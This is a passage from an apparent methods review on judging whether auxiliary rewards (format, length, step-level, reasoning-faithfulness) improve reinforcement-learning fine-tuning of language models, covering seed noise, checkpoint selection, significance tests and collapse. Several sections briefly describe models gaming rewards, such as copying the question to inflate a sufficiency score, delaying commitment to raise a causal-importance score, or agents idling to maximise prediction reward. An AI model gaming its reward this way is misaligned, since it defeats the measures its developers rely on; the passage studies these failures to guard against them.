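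Comparing rewards at a fixed step shows what a team gets if it trains for that long and stops, while comparing best checkpoints shows what it gets if it can monitor the run and go back to an earlier model. Jayadas and colleagues call their limit of 180 steps a matched horizon, but it matches only the maximum training length. At seed 42, the selected checkpoints came from step 170 for exact match, step 110 for F1 and step 100 for F1 with the floor.

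*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared ways of branching a solution during training in mathematics and programming, and rescored its arms under three checkpoint rules. Scores at the peak checkpoint were 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than scores at a fixed budget, and arms less than a point apart changed order depending on the rule. The paper also notes that most RLVR papers don't specify their rule. If one arm's peak score is compared with a baseline's final-checkpoint score taken from another paper, the difference in rules alone could produce a gain as large as many papers report.

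Selecting the checkpoint on a separate set of questions removes the selection bias from the reported score. *PragReST* (2026) generated new questions, discarded any that appeared in the training data, and scored all checkpoints of a model on the same sample. It then selected the checkpoint that scored best under the criterion used for the training reward. In a reward ablation, selecting by that criterion would apply a different standard to each arm, so all arms need a common measure such as exact match.

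Jayadas and colleagues had no separate set for selecting checkpoints, but they scored every checkpoint on every question. They could therefore select checkpoints on half of each benchmark and report the scores on the other half without running any model again.

It is less clear which selection rule finds the best model. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several rules on models trained on GSM8K. The last checkpoint was best in 2 of 12 cases, the checkpoints with the highest training or validation reward were best in 4 each, and the checkpoint chosen by the paper's own rule was best in 6. In another experiment, that rule's advantage on AMC 2023 was 2.5 to 5 points, or one or two of the 40 questions, so the ranking of the rules is uncertain.

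The simplest way to avoid checkpoint selection is to fix the scoring point in advance. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored each run at the first evaluation after it had used up its compute budget. However, a run whose performance happens to dip at that evaluation gets a low score.

### Results after 180 steps and after the full runs

The 180-step limit was a reasonable choice. It was the longest horizon that all nine runs reached, and it was set by the compute grant rather than by the scores. But the results change when the full length of each run is included. Differences and intervals in this table are in points, and seeds are listed in the order 42, 43 and 44.

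| Comparison | Up to step 180 | 95% interval | Full runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 minus exact match | 1.2, 1.9, 6.9 | −4.4 to 11.1 | 1.2, 2.7, 3.4 | −0.4 to 5.2 |
| Floored F1 minus exact match | 2.1, 2.8, 5.9 | −1.4 to 8.6 | 2.1, 4.9, −0.9 | −5.2 to 9.2 |
| Floored F1 minus F1 | 0.9, 0.9, −1.0 | −2.5 to 3.0 | 0.9, 2.2, −4.3 | −8.9 to 8.1 |

At seed 44, the exact-match run improved from 24.9% at step 180 to 31.8% at the end of training, overtaking the floored run, which finished at 30.9%. As a result, exact match came last at only two of the three seeds at the final checkpoint. If the rewards were equally good, an arm chosen in advance would come last at two or more of the three seeds 26% of the time.

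The t-test result changes in the opposite direction, with the p-value falling from 0.20 to 0.06. F1's lead over exact match at seed 44 fell from 6.9 points to 3.4, closer to the other two differences, which narrowed the interval. Longer training therefore weakens the evidence that exact match is the worst of the three rewards but strengthens the evidence that it is worse than F1.

The smaller lead also suggests that some of F1's early advantage at seed 44 came from faster learning. It is unknown whether more training would have eliminated the rest, since the F1 run scored highest at its last checkpoint.

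The horizon matters even more for the floor's effect, whose interval becomes three times as wide when training continues past step 180. This is mostly because plain F1 gained 3.4 points at seed 44 after that step, while the floored arm gained almost nothing. A paper that ran only seed 43 could have reported that the floor produced a gain of 2.2 points, and a paper that ran only seed 44 could have reported a loss of 4.3 points.

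### How unfinished answers explain the deficit

The models trained with exact match did badly largely because they often failed to finish, and unfinished attempts scored zero. On the four benchmarks that require combining several facts, 22.8% of their attempts ended without a usable answer or reached the limit on search turns, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor.

Every arm did best with two searches. Among finished attempts with that number, exact match was the most accurate at 38.6%, followed by F1 at 37.8% and floored F1 at 34.1%. The pattern is similar over all finished attempts. In the table below, the middle column averages the benchmark scores from the full runs, weighted by number of questions, and the last column divides that average by the share of attempts that finished.

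| Reward | Unfinished | Accuracy on all attempts | Accuracy on finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 24.7% | 32.0% |
| F1 | 12.7% | 27.5% | 31.5% |
| F1 with format floor | 5.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

Exact match trails F1 by about 2.8 points on all attempts, and its share of unfinished attempts is 10.1 percentage points higher. The gap would have closed if those extra attempts had finished and 27% of them had been correct. That is below the 32% accuracy of finished attempts, but the unfinished questions may have been harder. Failure to finish can therefore account for much of the gap, and possibly all of it, but comparing only finished attempts cannot show that exact match produces better reasoning.

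By the end of training, about 1% of attempts in both F1 arms reached the token limit, compared with 10% to 36% in the exact-match arm. The rewards may explain this difference. Exact match gives zero to both unfinished attempts and wrong answers, so a model that is usually wrong gains little by finishing. F1 gives many wrong answers partial credit, and the floor rewards any well-formed answer.

Jayadas and colleagues propose another explanation, that exact match often gives every answer in a group a reward of zero, which produces no update. At the early exact-match rate of about 4.5%, 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match if all questions were equally difficult. They did not record how often this happened, and they note that larger groups might solve the problem without changing the reward. Running exact match with a higher token limit and with larger groups would help distinguish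 between the two explanations.

### Tests over questions and tests over seeds

McNemar's test is a form of the sign test described earlier and uses only the questions on which two models differ. If only the first model is right on a questions and only the second on b, the test statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b)

In McNemar's test, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For one pair of models, *CircuitLens* reports 73 questions that only the first model solved and 35 that only the second solved, which gives a statistic of 38² / 108 = 13.4. The paper's p-value of 0.00033 comes from the exact version of the test. However, a paired t-interval on the five seed-by-seed differences between the models runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, which includes zero.

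The format floor is an even clearer example. The next table compares the floored and plain F1 models at each seed's best checkpoints over the full runs. The comparison weights all 51,713 questions equally and uses a standard error of 0.2 points, calculated with Wang's rule.

| Seed | Difference with the floor | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.3 points | 6 |
| 43 | 3.5 points | 17 |
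| 44 | −2.6 points | −12 |

A question-level test on any one of these pairs would give a highly significant result, in favour of the floor at two seeds and against it at the third. But a team could not use any one of these results to predict how the floor would affect its next training run.

A bootstrap over questions has the same problem because it also treats the two trained models as fixed. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often this leads to a false claim about a recipe. They trained 100,000 small neural networks for each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in a text, using the same code and settings but different random seeds. They then assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to an identical copy of it.

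A valid comparison would find a significant difference in about 5% of cases. The bootstrap found one in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. Selecting the best of 50 models on each side, using separate development data, only lowered this to 9% to 29%. Development scores were only weakly related to test scores, so selection did not remove the effect of random variation between training runs. The networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the reason for the errors applies to any training method with random variation.

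Larger benchmarks make this error more common because they make the test better at detecting differences between models, including those caused by seeds. Suppose two arms have the same reward, and seeds change a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the question-level standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, a test on one model from each arm finds a significant difference 44% of the time. With enough questions to reduce that standard error to 0.2 points, the rate rises to 78%.

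McNemar's test is still suitable for choosing which of two finished models to release. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the test on 500 questions to compare models trained with several reward designs. The test results apply only to those models, not to the reward designs in general.

Researchers can compare recipes by taking the difference on each question within each seed, then treating the seed averages as the data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes this procedure for image models with five seeds per arm. It averages the differences over the same prompts for each seed, then divides the standard deviation of the five averages by √5 to get the standard error, which does not include data noise.

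*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a bootstrap that covers both sources of uncertainty by resampling training seeds as well as test questions. It suits experiments with many seeds but is unreliable with three. F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points in the first 180 steps. Resampling the seeds alone gives an interval from 1.2 to 6.9 points, which must exclude zero because all three differences are positive, while the t-interval from the same numbers starts at −4.4. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it treats the three observed differences as the only ones that could occur.

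### Testing many comparisons

Each additional test adds another chance of a false gain. An ablation that compares five auxiliary rewards with an outcome-only arm on six benchmarks involves 30 tests. If no reward has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tests that share an outcome-only arm or similar benchmarks are not independent, which usually lowers the probability of at least one false gain but makes several at once more likely.

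Jayadas and colleagues could compare average scores in 18 ways, because they had three pairs of arms, three accuracy measures and two horizons. They rightly say that agreement between the three measures is not independent evidence, because all three score the same answers.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method limits the same chance with less loss of power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Once a product exceeds 0.05, that result and all later ones count as non-significant, while the earlier ones count as significant.

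The medical question-answering paper lists ten McNemar tests, seven with p-values below 0.05. The six smallest remain significant after Holm's correction. The seventh, which compares the untrained model with one of the trained ones, has p = 0.017. Holm's correction multiplies this by four, the number of tests remaining at that point, and the resulting 0.068 is no longer significant.

Correcting for multiple tests is difficult with very few seeds. With three arms and three seeds, the rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.037 for a named arm, so it can never pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for two tests. A sign-flip test has a similar limit. It assumes that if the reward has no effect, a positive difference is as likely as an equally large negative one. It then compares the observed average difference with the averages from every possible combination of plus and minus signs. With n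 seeds, its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three seeds and 0.0625 for five. Passing the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten tests requires at least nine seeds.

How many tests to correct for depends on which ones belong together. Mao and colleagues applied Holm's method separately to seven families of 10 to 150 tests. Separate families make sense when they answer different questions, but researchers have to define them before seeing the results, since splitting a large family afterwards weakens the correction. Singh and colleagues wrote down their primary comparisons in advance, corrected for those, and labelled analyses outside the plan as exploratory. Running new seeds is a further check. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments on choosing training problems, a gain with p = 0.033 on six seeds disappeared on eighteen new ones.

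## Which reported effects of format, length and step-level rewards exceed the noise

Many published comparisons of auxiliary rewards use only one training run per arm, so only a large difference is convincing. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, two equally good rewards will differ by more than 5.5 points in one comparison out of twenty. Few reported accuracy gains are that large. Effects on answer length, the content of the reasoning and the risk of collapse are often easier to distinguish from chance.

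### Format rewards

SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained a range of base models on maths problems, warns against format rewards. It reports that a rigid format requirement held back learning, particularly in base models that follow instructions poorly.

A penalty for unboxed answers can cause GRPO to discourage correct solutions. Suppose a correct boxed answer earns 1, a wrong boxed answer 0 and any unboxed answer −1. In a group of eight answers, four are boxed but wrong, and four are unboxed, including the only correct one. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives each wrong boxed answer an advantage of 1 and the correct solution an advantage of −1. A model that rarely boxes its answers will often produce groups like this, and training will then make its correct solutions less likely.

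The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the harm is hard to establish because results from weak base models are noisy. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the released SimpleRL-Zoo models, the smallest model's MATH500 score had the 6.5-point standard deviation mentioned earlier. They had no matching model trained with a format reward, so their scores can't be used to test the warning.

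*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* found nearly the opposite for search agents, as described earlier. Both results may be right, since a model that omits the box around a maths answer loses only the credit for that answer, while an agent that writes a badly formed search call doesn't get the information it needs.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* reports the largest isolated effect of a format reward. Removing the reward lowered claim-detection accuracy by 9.25 points. With about 400 graded answers, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2 points for the difference. Adding 2 points of training noise in each arm raises it to 3.5, so the drop is still about 2.7 standard errors. But removing the reward also raised the F1 score by 2.8 points, and F1 may be the better measure for this task. The format reward had a real effect, but whether it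 improved performance depends on the measure.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter search agent discussed earlier, a format floor produced more valid answers but no clear change in accuracy. Qwen models' double-digit gains from format-only rewards are also not evidence that a format bonus helps, because they are measured against the untrained model rather than a model trained with only an outcome reward.

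### Length rewards and accuracy

Aggarwal and Welleck trained two versions of L1, one to match a requested length and one to stay below it. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared both with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and found no improvement, which they said was expected for models trained to prioritise short answers. However, Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR, which other researchers had made by improving the distilled model with reinforcement learning. Comparing L1 with DeepScaleR gives a very different result.

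The table also includes two of the three Open-RS models, which Dang and Ngo (2025) trained from the distilled model. They trained the first two with rewards for correctness and format, on different sets of problems. For Open-RS3, they replaced the correctness reward with one that is higher for shorter correct answers. Differences are in points, and the standard errors in brackets cover only prediction noise.

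| Comparison | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact minus distilled model | −4.3 (1.8) | 0.0 (2.1) | −1.0 (1.7) | 1.7 (0.5) |
| L1-Max minus distilled model | −1.0 (2.0) | −1.3 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.3) | −0.2 (0.2) |
| L1-Exact minus DeepScaleR | −12.6 (2.3) | −8.0 (1.9) | −5.7 (1.9) | −1.2 (0.7) |
| L1-Max minus DeepScaleR | −9.3 (2.5) | −9.3 (2.1) | −3.0 (2.4) | −3.1 (0.6) |
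| Open-RS3 minus Open-RS2 | −1.6 (2.8) | 2.0 (2.7) | −3.8 (2.5) | 0.1 (0.6) |

L1-Exact lost most of the accuracy that DeepScaleR had gained. Its losses on the two AIME contests are still 3.2 and 2.2 standard errors after allowing for data noise, using a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. Together, these losses are good evidence that the model became less accurate on contest problems.

These results are weaker evidence about the length reward itself, because L1's training also changed the prompts and the token limit, and the table has no arm that continued training DeepScaleR without a length term. L1 is also meant to trade accuracy for brevity, so a fair test would give DeepScaleR the same token budget. On long contest problems, a model that stops early will probably miss some answers it could have reached with more tokens.

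Comparing Open-RS3 with Open-RS2 comes closer to isolating the effect of a length term, although Dang and Ngo also changed the prompt. Open-RS3 scores 1.0 point lower on average across the six benchmarks in the re-evaluation, with a 95% interval of −2.6 to 0.7 for the difference. That interval covers only the randomness of sampled answers. Each model was trained only once, so the true effect of the reward could easily be several points in either direction.

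According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, Dang and Ngo originally reported gains of 10 to 15% for the Open-RS models on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but none of the three models improved significantly in the re-evaluation. Even within the re-evaluation, Open-RS3's change on AIME 2025 was +2.4 points in the main results and −1.0 in a separate analysis of repeated sampling, so a team with only one of these results might have reported either a gain or a loss.

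*JustRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a deliberately simple recipe, then added common extras, including a penalty for overlong answers. With the penalty, the AIME 2024 score levelled off at about 50%, versus about 55% without it. The paper attributes the loss to reduced exploration, since a model penalized for long attempts will try fewer of them.

Training noise of 2 points can produce a five-point gap between two runs, and the small benchmark adds further noise. *JustRL* is stronger evidence that a plain recipe can do well than that length penalties do harm.

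### Why effects on length are easier to detect

Each answer counts only as right or wrong toward accuracy, but answers can differ in length by thousands of tokens. A length reward also acts directly on length, and any effect on accuracy is indirect.

Suppose a reward halves the average AIME answer from 12,000 tokens to 6,000. A reasonable guess at the standard deviation of answer length is 9,200 tokens, Yuan and colleagues' figure for a single AIME question. Ten runs on 30 questions give each arm 300 answers, so its average length has a standard error of 9,200/√300, or about 530 tokens. The difference between two arms has a standard error of about 750 tokens, and the 6,000-token reduction is eight times that. An accuracy difference measured on the same answers has a standard error of about 2 points, even without counting the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

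Differences between training seeds also seem unlikely to halve reasoning length, since it varied little across Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek runs. The outcome-only arm is still necessary because ordinary reinforcement learning can also shorten answers, as it did for Limozin and colleagues.

### Step-level rewards for medical reasoning

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest accuracy gains from a step-level reward among these studies. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical questions with a search tool. The outcome-only arm rewarded a correct final answer. In a second arm, a language-model judge also scored every step against criteria that clinicians helped write, such as whether a search addressed a specific gap in the evidence. A third arm received the judge's feedback as one score for the whole attempt.

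The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. In the last two rows, the models first learned from worked examples by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Outcome only | With whole-attempt score | With step scores | Gain from step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 6.8 |
| 4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 4.7 |
| 1.7B after worked examples | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 1.1 |
| 4B after worked examples | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 2.1 |

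The paper's abstract gives the gain over outcome-only training as 5.8 points, which matches the average of the first two rows. Its introduction gives 10.8 points, which the results do not support. It also credits the step-level reward with gains of 9.2 and 8.7 points, but those are measured against the agents before any reinforcement learning, so they include the effect of the outcome reward.

Question sampling can't explain the two larger gains. Even if each benchmark had only 300 questions, Wang's rule would give the average difference a standard error of about 1.1 points. Training noise is the bigger worry, because the paper reports one score per arm without an interval. If training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points per run, the 6.8-point gain is 2.4 standard errors and the 4.7-point gain is 1.7.

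The four rows use different models and starting points, so they can only roughly substitute for repeated runs. Step-level feedback gains an average of 3.7 points over no feedback, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.8. Its advantage over whole-attempt feedback is more consistent, at 6.3, 4.4, 3.3 and 2.4 points, which averages 4.1 with an interval from 1.4 to 6.8. Feedback on single steps therefore seems to work better than the same kind of feedback on the whole attempt. The evidence that it beats no feedback is decent but less certain.

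The gain is also uneven across benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model without worked examples, accuracy rose by 17.5 points on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the average gain, and scores on the other six rose by 2.5 points on average. On health questions from MMLU-Pro, the model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

Worked examples reduced the average gain from 5.8 points to 1.6. A likely reason is that the examples already taught much of the behaviour that the judge rewards. However, each cell had only one run, so this reduction is also uncertain.

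How Zhang and colleagues combine the two signals may matter as much as the judge's criteria. They normalise each signal separately and then add a small fraction of the step signal:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.05 × step advantage

Normalising the outcome and step rewards separately before adding them keeps the step reward's effect small when every answer in a group is wrong. The outcome advantage is then zero, and a step advantage of 2 contributes only 0.1. If the rewards were added first and the sum normalised, the step reward alone would determine the advantage, and the same step could receive the full 2.

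The paper has no arm with shuffled step scores, which would show whether the content of the judge's scores caused the gain. It does show that the criteria affect behaviour in specific ways. For example, leaving out the criteria for gathering evidence lowered the score for gathering evidence by 8.3 points. But the behaviour scores use the same criteria as the reward, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The paper also compares these scores only with those of the untrained models and the whole-attempt arm, not with those of the outcome-only arm.

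### Rewards that change the reasoning but not the accuracy

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) try to change the reasoning itself. They define two measures and add each to the outcome reward.

The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k of its original answer. With T tokens in total,

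CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and never changes its mind, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.18 using natural logarithms.

For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a separate model reads the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

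Outcome rewards alone did not reliably improve CIR or SR. Across 40 puzzle and maths tasks, CIR fell on 19 and SR fell on 17. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both, while accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome-only arm. The result therefore concerns behaviour rather than accuracy, as Yu and colleagues also say.

Both rewards can be gamed. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers built a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and that version also improved. A model could raise CIR without reasoning any better by not committing to an answer until the last few tokens. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because SR rose under the CIR reward.

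The researchers detected no difference in accuracy, but the paper gives no margin for how large a loss would still count as equal. In one comparison, the outcome-only arm finished slightly ahead, which the researchers attributed to chance after further experiments. Three seeds per arm and 2 points of training noise would give an interval of about 4.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so a study of that size could miss a loss of two or three points.

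Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy didn't rise because a reward for better reasoning adds little accuracy on tasks the model can learn without reasoning. On tasks that ended with low CIR and low SR, models trained to reason scored 5.3 points lower on average than models trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, they scored 18 points higher.

Giving the model 512 expert traces before reinforcement learning helped more than the auxiliary rewards did. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, the traces raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.75. Accuracy also ended well above the roughly 30% that the model reached without them. The traces contained information about how to solve the tasks, which neither CIR nor SR provides.

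### Varying the weight of a process reward

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the weight of a process reward while keeping everything else fixed. They trained a 107-million-parameter model on synthetic stories about people and objects, for which a program can check both the answer and the full chain of steps. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns

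reward = λ × trace + (1 − λ)

where "trace" is 1 if every step matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 1 on two mixes of training data.

With only the outcome reward (λ = 0), the model scored lower on problems that require inferring a missing event than it had before reinforcement learning. Setting λ to 0.2 was enough to prevent this drop on both data mixes. On problems that require tracking events forwards, gains were largest at λ = 0.8.

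GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may explain why such a small weight was enough. When every answer in a group is correct, the division cancels the weight λ, so the advantages are the same at 0.2 as at 0.8. The weight matters only when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

The evaluation also requires a matching trace, so a model that finds the missing event but describes the steps differently gets no credit. The outcome-only arm is therefore tested on something its reward does not measure. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding traces produces better traces. Scoring only the final answers would show whether rewarding traces also helps the model solve more problems.

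With 2,160 problems of the missing-event type, the noise from sampling questions is only about 0.9 points. The paper gives bootstrap intervals for its comparisons of data mixes, such as 4.5 to 6.4 points for a lead of 5.5. The bootstrap resamples questions but not seeds, and the paper gives no such intervals for the test of λ. Each weight has only one run per data mix, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as a reliable ranking.

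The outcome-only arm came last out of six on both mixes, which provides some reassurance because this would happen only one time in 36 if the weight made no difference. The order of the positive weights is much less certain. In a separate test on one of the mixes, changing the number of sampled answers per question to eight sharply reduced performance on the forward-tracking problems for no obvious reason, so single runs of this model can evidently go wrong.

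### Collapse

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* has far stronger evidence on stability than most papers. Training collapsed in all eleven runs that combined the paper's reward for better predictions of the next observation with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The runs covered several model sizes, reward weights and group sizes. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, because the easiest way to predict what comes next is to stay where nothing happens.

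If eleven independent runs all collapse, the true rate is probably at least 76%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the baseline level, which is much better evidence of the cause than the number of collapses. The finding applies to this combination of reward and normalisation. Outside the eleven, one run in a simpler synthetic environment stalled without reaching the same end state, and another avoided collapse because the researchers withdrew the reward early.

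The paper also turned the prediction task into an additional training loss, so that the model learned to write the next observation directly. This avoided collapse in the 4-billion-parameter ALFWorld runs and seemed to improve the agents. Then placebo arms trained on shuffled observations or random words did better still:

| Training seed | Real observations | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.6% | 78.8% (average of several arms) |
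| 42 | 57.9% | 67.9% (one arm) |

A control with the same amount of computation but no text to predict scored 48.6%. Most individual scores are multiples of 1/140, so the test probably had 140 tasks. At that size, a ten-point difference between two models is about 2.5 standard errors. Two seeds are too few to establish that nonsense works better than real observations, but the results cast serious doubt on the idea that learning about the environment caused the gain. Without the placebo arms, the paper could have reported a 20-point benefit from predicting observations.

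At 8 billion parameters, training with the loss on real observations collapsed on two of three seeds, while the third gave the best result of any real-observation arm. A study with one seed could therefore have reported either a collapse or a strong improvement, depending on the seed.

Verma reports the opposite pattern: his 4-billion-parameter search agent collapsed when trained on the F1 reward alone, but not when trained on a five-part reward. An earlier version that added the parts together also collapsed when the model learned to exploit it. The stable version weighted the other parts in proportion to correctness.

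Suppose a poor answer has an F1 of 0.3 and a behaviour score of 0.8, and a perfect answer has an F1 of 1 and a behaviour score of 0. Adding the scores gives the poor answer 1.1 and the perfect one 1.0. A simple gate that multiplies F1 by one plus the behaviour score gives them 0.54 and 1.0, so the perfect answer scores higher. Verma uses a smoother function for the same purpose.

The limits of single-seed comparisons apply here. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, the F1 arm collapsed temporarily at one of three seeds. If F1 and the gated reward each collapsed in a third of runs, 22% of single pairs of runs would still show a collapse with F1 but not with the gated reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* also found F1 less stable than exact match, so F1's instability is fairly credible, but there is less evidence that the gated reward prevents collapse.

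### How many runs a claim about collapse needs

Collapse is a yes-or-no outcome, so each run provides little information. If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%. If none of ten does, it could be as high as 26%.

Fisher's exact test can be used to compare two arms. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both arms have the same collapse rate. When every run of one arm collapses and no run of the other does, three runs per arm give p = 0.10 and four give p = 0.03. Reaching p < 0.05 therefore takes at least four runs per arm, and four are enough only if the separation is complete. Two collapses out of three against none out of three give p = 0.40.

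Most differences are less extreme. The next table gives the approximate number of runs per arm for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Collapse rate in one arm | Collapse rate in the other | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 |
| 30% | 10% | 72 |

Few teams have the compute for 25 runs per arm at full size. They can instead compare collapse counts on a smaller model, or test the suspected cause by removing it, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* did with the normalisation. Either way, they have to define collapse beforehand, for example as a success rate that stays below a tenth of the run's peak for 50 steps. Otherwise they may count a run that dips and recovers as a collapse in one arm but not in the other.

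### The arguments for outcome-only rewards and for shaping

Part of the case for outcome-only rewards is that an auxiliary reward should have to justify its added complexity. It adds a weight to tune, gives the model something to exploit and often requires a second model. Most of the accuracy gains above are either within training noise or lack a control for other causes. In ALFWorld and the shopping environment WebShop, no version of the prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* measurably beat a baseline with the same normalisation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and *JustRL* also show that models can improve substantially with simple rewards.

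Supporters of shaping can reply that outcome rewards work well where the model already succeeds fairly often, and that many of the tests use such tasks. If all the sampled answers are wrong, the model can learn nothing from the outcome reward. In the medical experiments without worked examples, the weaker model gained more from step scores than the stronger one. This fits the argument, but the two-point difference is too small to rely on.

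The ALFWorld agents also rarely succeeded, and the dense reward severely harmed their performance. When success is rare, an auxiliary reward helps if scoring well on it usually leads towards solving the task, but does damage if the model can score well by doing nothing useful. Shaping can therefore both help and harm most when success is rare. Gating the auxiliary reward on correctness removes the danger but also most of the benefit, since a fully gated reward gives no signal when every answer is wrong. Normalising the correctness and auxiliary rewards separately and giving the auxiliary one a small weight, as in the medical experiments, seems a better compromise.

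The case for reward shaping is much stronger when the rewarded behaviour is itself the goal. Shorter answers take less compute, readable reasoning is easier to check, and a doctor may reasonably prefer an answer that cites the right evidence. Researchers with these goals only need to show that the behaviour improves and that accuracy does not fall by more than an acceptable amount. The improvement in behaviour is usually easy to show, but few of these papers have enough runs to rule out an unacceptable drop in accuracy.

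| Effect | Claim it supports | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense prediction reward with standard-deviation normalisation causes collapse (*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*) | Stability | 11 of 11 runs, and removing the normalisation prevents it | Strong for this combination |
| Length rewards shorten answers | Behaviour | A halving would be about eight standard errors with ten evaluation runs on AIME | Strong, if an outcome-only arm is present |
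| Rewards for CIR and SR change the reasoning (Yu and colleagues) | Behaviour | Both measures rise, including under a stricter version of SR | Fairly strong for behaviour; no margin for the accuracy null |
| L1 is less accurate than DeepScaleR on AIME | Accuracy with short answers | 8 to 13 points lower in ten evaluation runs | Fairly strong for the models, weak for the reward |
| Step scores beat outcome-only training without worked examples (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy | 6.8 and 4.7 points, one score per arm | Moderate |
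| Process reward improves matching traces (Zhu and colleagues) | Behaviour | Same direction on two data mixes, one run each | Moderate |
| Format reward in claim detection | Accuracy | 9.25 points on about 400 answers, with F1 moving the other way | Moderate for an effect, unclear whether it helps |
| Step scores after worked examples (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy | 1.1 and 2.1 points, one score per arm | Weak |
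| Length penalty in *JustRL* lowers accuracy | Accuracy | About 5 points on 30 questions | Weak |
| Gated reward prevents the collapse seen with F1 (Verma) | Stability | A search agent that failed with one reward and survived with the other | Weak |
| Rigid format rewards harm weak base models (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Accuracy | Plausible mechanism, with an opposite result for search agents | Weak |
| Shorter-is-better reward in Open-RS3 | Accuracy | −1.0 points, from −2.6 to 0.7 before training noise | No effect visible, but one of several points is possible |

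## A test that would settle whether an auxiliary reward matters

Most of the accuracy comparisons above end without a verdict. When a difference is smaller than the noise, either the auxiliary reward does nothing or the experiment was too small to detect what it does. Researchers can tell these apart only if they decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then train enough seeds to rule out anything larger. For a claim about final accuracy, the steps are:

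1. State the claim and the smallest effect of interest.
2. Set the equivalence margin.
3. Run a pilot to estimate the noise.
4. Fix the seeds, horizon, checkpoint rule and primary benchmark in writing.
5. Train both arms on the same seeds.
6. Report the interval and the verdict it supports.

A testable claim specifies the model, task, training length and measure. For example, an experiment could test whether a format floor of 0.1 changes the average exact-match score of a 0.8-billion-parameter search agent after 180 steps. No single experiment could test the broader claim that format rewards help reasoning.

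The smallest effect of interest depends on the resources the reward requires. A gain of half a point may justify a format check that takes no extra compute. If a reward needs a judge model that adds 30% to the compute, a reasonable threshold is whatever the outcome-only arm gains from 30% more training. The equivalence margin δ usually equals the smallest effect of interest. Researchers have to set it before seeing results, because otherwise they can widen it until the results fall within it.

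### Equivalence by two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With d as the observed mean difference and SE as its standard error, the two tests are:

(d + δ) / SE > 1.645

(δ − d) / SE > 1.645

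Passing the first test rules out a loss of δ or more, and passing the second rules out a gain of δ or more. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

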